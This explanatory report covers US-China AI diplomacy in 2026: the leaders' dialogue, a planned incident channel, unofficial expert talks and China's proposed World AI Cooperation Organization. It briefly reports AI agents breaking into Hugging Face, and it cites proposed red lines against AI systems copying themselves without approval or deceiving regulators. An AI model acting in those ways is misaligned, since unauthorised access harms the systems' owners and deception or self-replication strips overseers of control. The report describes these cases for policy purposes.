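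The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two announcements side by side, and they otherwise match almost word for word. The different names do no harm because everyone knows what they refer to, but the governments will need to be more careful when they define an incident.

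Trump also limited what the dialogue could achieve. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. His remark reflects the leading country's concern that cooperation will help its rival more.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more ambitious agenda. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues consider this area harder. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected.

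Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi wanted AI to always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not explain what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

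By early December, neither government seems to have published any terms or confirmed that the new dialogue had held its November session. The official record of the roughly 30 months since Geneva contains one sentence on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a planned channel and a promise of guardrails, but no shared definition, test or assessment method. The Network took less time to go from its launch to its first guidance, even though the United States had partly withdrawn from its work.

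The United States and China have not found technical subjects easier than political ones. Their leaders could agree on a broad principle about nuclear weapons in a single meeting because they did not have to give up or reveal anything. Agreeing on a test method takes experts, preparation and some disclosure. Hass's advice for the new dialogue is therefore modest. He wants both sides to agree on the agenda before they meet, and sees AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure as the most pressing subject.

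### What an incident channel would need

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, and a July break-in showed how it might be used. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an attack coming from American computers.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about and appoint technical staff to do it. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, which is reasonable for reports to a regulator but too slow for a hotline. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*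 (2026) notes that public statements had not identified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Experts have different incidents in mind. Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, of Brookings, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a Chinese website without permission but did no harm would count under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. Bucknall and colleagues list a common definition of an AI incident among the protocols that rivals could work on. Working on that definition is probably the best place for the dialogue to start, and it would reveal very little about anyone's models.

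A warning is useful only if the other side believes it. Chinese officials might think there is a 20% chance that an intrusion into a hospital was deliberate when the United States tells them it was an accident. If they assume that the Americans would say this after 90% of real accidents, but also after 60% of deliberate attacks as a cover, the message should lower their estimate only to 14%.

If the Americans send records of the agent's actions that the Chinese can check, and an attacker could fake these only 5% of the time, the chance of an attack falls to about 1%. Research on verification would therefore make the channel much more useful, and Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the easier things to share. Timing also matters, because a government that reports an intrusion before the victim has noticed it is very unlikely to be the attacker.

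The records could be sensitive, since they may show how the agent got in. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives will depend on how well the two sides protect such information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He may be right about large agreements, but an incident channel requires less of the two governments than most alternatives, because each wants to avoid a war over an accident.

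### Unofficial talks and China's safety institute

Experts have been meeting for longer than officials. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In *From Geneva*, David Edelman of MIT, one of the American participants, says such meetings let people explore where policies could overlap while their governments keep "total deniability". Officials rarely have time to discuss one subject for a hundred hours, and they can drop any idea from the talks that proves embarrassing. Edelman says both sides worry about terrorists and other non-state groups using AI for biological weapons or hacking. Hass adds that several meetings can seem to achieve nothing before a sudden step forward.

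The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Their 2024 statement from Beijing proposed red lines for AI, including systems copying themselves without approval or deceiving regulators. The scientists could be more specific than the US and Chinese governments have been in anything they have published together, because the statement did not commit anyone to act.

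It is hard to tell how much these meetings have changed policy. The talks depend on deniability, which also hides their influence, because a government can adopt an idea without revealing where it came from. Some of the enthusiasm for the meetings comes from people with a stake in them. Saad Siddiqui, for example, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues, and both of the teams he belongs to treat expert meetings as useful groundwork.

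China has had a counterpart to the government safety institutes since February 2025, when several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, whereas the British and American institutes are part of their governments and have their own testing staff. It mainly gives foreigners a point of contact on AI safety in China.

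This arrangement complicates joint technical work. An official from CAISI, the American institute, can speak for part of the US Commerce Department, but a professor from Tsinghua cannot commit a Chinese ministry. The American side has a similar but smaller problem. Trump's order of June 2026 gave the lead on access to new models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Tanner and colleagues describe NIST, which houses CAISI, as having only a consultative role. The governments may therefore not send the institutes best able to compare test methods to the dialogue. Triolo suggests that existing safety institutes could staff the incident channel, which would give CAISI and CnAISDA a practical reason to work together.

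### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at a summit in South Korea that autumn. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports Xi's view that it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organization at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where Chinese officials plan to base it.

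None of the signatories is a major Western democracy. Tanner and colleagues report that officials and experts discussed the launch privately later that month. Speakers noted that the high-level signatories were mostly large emerging economies, with few from Africa, and said the launch was more about optics than clear commitments. They contrasted it with the help that Chinese companies already give poorer countries by releasing models that anyone can download. American and European think tanks ran the forum, so its participants were unlikely to be enthusiastic. But China's own description of the organisation as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation also lacks detail.

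The organisation could write its own standards and tests, but China has little need for it to do so. Chinese experts already lead dozens of AI projects at ISO and IEC, and CAICT leads the testing system that grew out of the ITU's standard. Standards from ISO, IEC and the ITU reach almost every country and may carry weight in trade disputes. WTO law generally recognises a body as a source of international standards only if it is open to all WTO members and has a recognised role in standardisation. A new organisation of 29 countries would have to earn that recognition. A rival set of standards would also undercut the ones China has worked to get adopted elsewhere.

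Members are more likely to use the organisation to learn existing Chinese methods. A ministry that accepts a Chinese model, staff training and a free test from CAICT has in effect chosen a protocol without a vote. The United States offers a competing package. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026. In July the State Department invited applications for funding to build a platform that would speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. Several participants in the July discussion worried that the two initiatives would encourage governments to see AI governance as a choice between two camps.

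The United States and China could diverge soonest on AI agents, which neither the Network's guidance nor SC 42's test project covers. Tanner and colleagues report concern that the two countries may adopt different standards for agents. Neither has an established method to give up, so agreeing on a common one would be easiest now, before each builds laboratories and trains partners around its own protocol.
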